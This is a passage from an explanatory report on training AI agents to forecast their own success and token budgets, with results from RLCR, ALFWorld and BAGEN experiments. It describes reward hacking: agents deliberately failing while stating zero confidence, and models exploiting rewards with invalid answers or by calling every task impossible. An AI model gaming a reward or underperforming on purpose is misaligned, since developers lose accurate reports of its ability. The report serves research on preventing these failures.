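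Only the last term depends on c, and it is smallest when c equals p. An agent with a 35 percent chance of success scores 0.77 on average if it states 35 percent and 0.63 if it states 73 percent.

Without the square, the reward would be 1 minus the absolute difference between c and Y, and the same agent would earn about 0.55 on average by stating 35 percent but 0.65 by stating zero. Training would therefore push its estimates towards 0 and 100 percent.

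Even the squared version has a loophole when developers use it alone. An agent that fails on purpose and states zero confidence gets a perfect 1, while an honest attempt averages 0.77. Adding 1 to the reward for each success closes the loophole. A calibrated agent's average reward is then 1 + p², where p is its chance of success, so failing on purpose still gets 1 but an honest attempt averages 1.12.

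The relative weight of the two parts matters, because if the developer counted the estimate twice as heavily as success, failing on purpose would again earn more reward on every task with less than a 50 percent chance of success. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They worked out which rewards prevent it and found that it can happen on ordinary question sets when the reward allows it.

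Developers can also choose a sound reward that penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of success, an error of 20 points in either direction lowers its expected squared reward by 0.04. Under one alternative that Tan and colleagues tested, stating 70 percent lowers the expected reward by 0.055, while stating 30 percent lowers it by 0.032. An honest estimate still earns the most, but an agent that cannot learn to be exactly right has a reason to estimate low.

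### Single answers

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined success and the squared reward in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer questions from a set of paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary facts. They compared it with a copy trained only to answer correctly.

| | Correct answers | ECE | AUROC |
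|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Familiar questions, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six unfamiliar question sets, correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six unfamiliar question sets, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The copy trained only on correctness scored the same as if it had stated 100 percent confidence every time. Its calibration on the unfamiliar questions was also worse than before training, when the ECE was 0.40. This supports the suspicion that rewarding only correct answers can make a model more overconfident.

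RLCR improved both discrimination and calibration, whereas a recalibration formula normally improves only calibration. The reward seems to have mattered more than thinking about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the other copy to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on familiar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Training on the outcome of a whole run

An agent can take a sensible step in a run that still fails, a problem that does not arise with a single answer. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara trained agents to state, with each action, the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. After the attempt ended, he scored every estimate against the same final result.

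The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. In each of 120 rounds, the agent made six attempts at each of four tasks, for a total of 2,880 attempts. Hathidara tried four versions of the reward and a control. The control rewarded the agent for completing tasks and writing its confidence in the right format, but not for accurate estimates.

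| | Untrained | Control | Trained on estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 20% | 19% | 19–20% |
| Average confidence | 48% | 47% | 8–16% |
| ECE | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04–0.05 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Success among the 10% most confident early steps | 49% | 47% | 56–66% |

Much of the fall in ECE came from learning the base rate, as Hathidara acknowledges. Failed attempts went on for longer, so only 5.7 percent of all steps belonged to successful ones. An agent that estimated a 5.7 percent chance of success at every step would have had an ECE near zero and a Brier score of about 0.054, roughly as good as the trained agents'. Recalibrating the untrained agent's estimates might have achieved the same improvement, but the experiment did not test this.

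In one version, the reward itself probably kept the estimates too high. To stop the agent from giving only extreme answers, Hathidara added a small bonus, 0.4c(1 − c), which is largest when the agent's stated confidence c is 50 percent. With that bonus, the agent maximizes its expected reward by reporting (p + 0.2)/1.4 instead of the true probability p. When p is 5.7 percent, that estimate is 18 percent. The agent's average confidence was 16 percent, so it may have learned to give almost exactly the estimate that maximizes the reward.

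The AUROC figures are better evidence that the agent learned something about individual tasks. The 10 percent of early steps with the highest confidence also came from successful attempts more often than before. Both measures improved more than they did in the control.

### Task difficulty or foresight

A high AUROC can reflect task difficulty or run length instead of foresight, so Hathidara controlled for both. Hathidara first measured how much a forecaster could gain from length alone by scoring each step purely on how early it came. Over all steps, this rule reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the untrained agent's attempts, compared with 0.74 for the agent's own confidence, because most late steps belonged to long, failing attempts.

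Restricting the comparison to the first three steps removes this advantage, and the rule drops to 0.50. Hathidara then compared the early estimates in two more ways to separate task difficulty from foresight. One replaced each estimate with the average estimate for its task, so only differences between tasks counted. The other compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, so task difficulty could not improve the result.

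| Early estimates compared | Untrained AUROC | Trained AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Task averages | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

The training mainly taught the agent which tasks were hard. It did not detectably improve the agent's ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. That result is uncertain, because only 15 to 20 of the 128 test tasks had both successful and failed attempts. A stricter comparison, between attempts at the same step of the same task, also showed no significant change.

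Even the gain between tasks came partly from the trained agents' estimates becoming informative sooner. In one test, the untrained agent stated exactly 50 percent at the first step of all 64 tasks, and its estimates became informative only after it had seen the result of an action. The trained agents could rank tasks at the first step, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70. But if a supervisor had waited three steps and kept only the half of the tasks with the highest confidence, the success rate would have been 36 percent with the untrained agent and 35 to 36 percent with the trained ones.

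The training method may explain why the agent learned to recognize hard tasks instead of failing attempts. If all six attempts at a task fail, the training lowers the agent's confidence on that task from the first step. The agent can learn what a failing attempt looks like only from tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail.

The evidence from other settings is weaker. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training improved the early comparison between attempts at the same task only slightly, from an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.51, which is still close to guessing. Hathidara could not tell whether the reward for accurate estimates had caused the improvement. With a 14-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, the overall AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, which could be due to chance. In a simulated online shop, the agents succeeded on fewer than 2 percent of attempts, too few to test anything.

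A developer can use this kind of training to decide at the start whether to give a task to an agent or a person. There is little evidence yet that it helps in deciding when to stop an attempt that has gone wrong.

### Training agents to forecast their budget

Lin and colleagues, whose BAGEN study found that untrained models underestimate their remaining budget, also trained small models to do better. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B on correct forecasts for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, which raised its accuracy at predicting whether a run would succeed from 25.5 percent to about 90 percent. They take this as a sign that the model already had the ability. But accuracy is a weak measure here, since a model that fails nearly every puzzle could score well by always predicting failure.

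Forecasting the remaining tokens proved harder. The model's ranges contained the true figure 10.5 percent of the time before training, and 47 percent of the time after the examples and a round of reinforcement learning. The 47 percent, which the paper presents as a ceiling, applies to one model on one puzzle and depends on how wide the ranges are. Teaching the model to give ranges 1,000 tokens wide raised the share above 90 percent, though the middle of the range was then typically off by 170 percent. The reward is higher for narrower ranges, so it partly determines how often they contain the true figure.

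The results varied widely between tasks. After training, the model's ranges contained the true figure 57 percent of the time for search questions and 79 percent of the time for costs in the simulated warehouse. They never contained it for software problems from SWE-bench, the closest of the four tasks to paid work, and barely half of the model's answers there were in a usable format.

Reinforcement learning without the examples failed completely. The model either declared every task impossible or exploited the reward by giving invalid answers. As with deliberate failure, training reinforced the behaviour that earned the most reward instead of the behaviour the researchers wanted.

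### Stopping runs early

Even an untrained model's estimates can save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if they had stopped each run as soon as the model predicted that it could not succeed.

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 124 of 215 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 123 of 221 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 101 of 183 |
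| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 140 of 306 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 62 of 169 |

The rule also stopped some runs that would have succeeded, which lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs of 100,000 tokens each, and 40 of them fail. Halving the tokens used on failures saves 2 million tokens. If the rule also loses three successes, it saves about 670,000 tokens per lost success, or nearly seven runs' worth. That is a good trade if someone can simply run the lost tasks again, but a bad one if each task has a single chance and a success is worth far more than the tokens.

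The real savings would be smaller, because these figures don't include the overhead of asking for an estimate at every turn. On the search questions, the rule saved almost nothing, since most runs ended before the model detected a problem.

### Transfer to new tasks and larger models

Training seems to transfer only partly to unfamiliar tasks. Compared with ordinary training, RLCR more than halved the ECE on unfamiliar questions, to 0.21, but that is still large and seven times the ECE on familiar questions. Budget forecasts transferred worse. When Lin and colleagues tested models on a task they had not trained on, the models kept only 17 to 36 percent of the reward they had earned on the original task. That comparison is rough, because one task may be harder than the other. But the models' ranges were also poor, containing the true figure 10.5 percent of the time in one test and never in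 the other two.

Hathidara trained a separate agent for each environment and did not test whether an agent trained in one was calibrated in another. The training mainly taught agents which tasks are hard, and this may be what transfers least to other environments. An agent that has learned that it rarely completes certain household tasks has learned nothing about repairing software. If it carries over its low average confidence, it may be too pessimistic about work it can do.

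An alternative is to leave the model unchanged and train a separate predictor on its internal activity, as Sarfati and colleagues did with their probes. *VLAConf* (2026) applies this idea to models that control robots and reports more informative success estimates, even on altered versions of standard benchmarks. A separate predictor avoids the risk that the agent will learn to fail on purpose, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to users of their most capable systems.

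Damani and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Hathidara all trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and no published study seems to have tested the same training on a leading agent. The method could work better there, since a more capable model may be better at identifying its own weaknesses. But strong agents also produce fewer failures to learn from. An agent with a 97 percent chance of success on a task would succeed in all six attempts about 83 percent of the time, leaving no failures to compare with the successes.

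A company that already trains its agents by reinforcement learning could add a reward for accurate estimates at little extra cost, because it has to run and mark thousands of attempts anyway. Marking the work correctly is the larger difficulty. If an agent's code passes the training tests 80 percent of the time but is right only 60 percent of the time, the reward will teach the agent to state 80 percent confidence. That is an accurate estimate of how often the code passes the tests, but it is 20 points too high as an estimate of how often the code is right.
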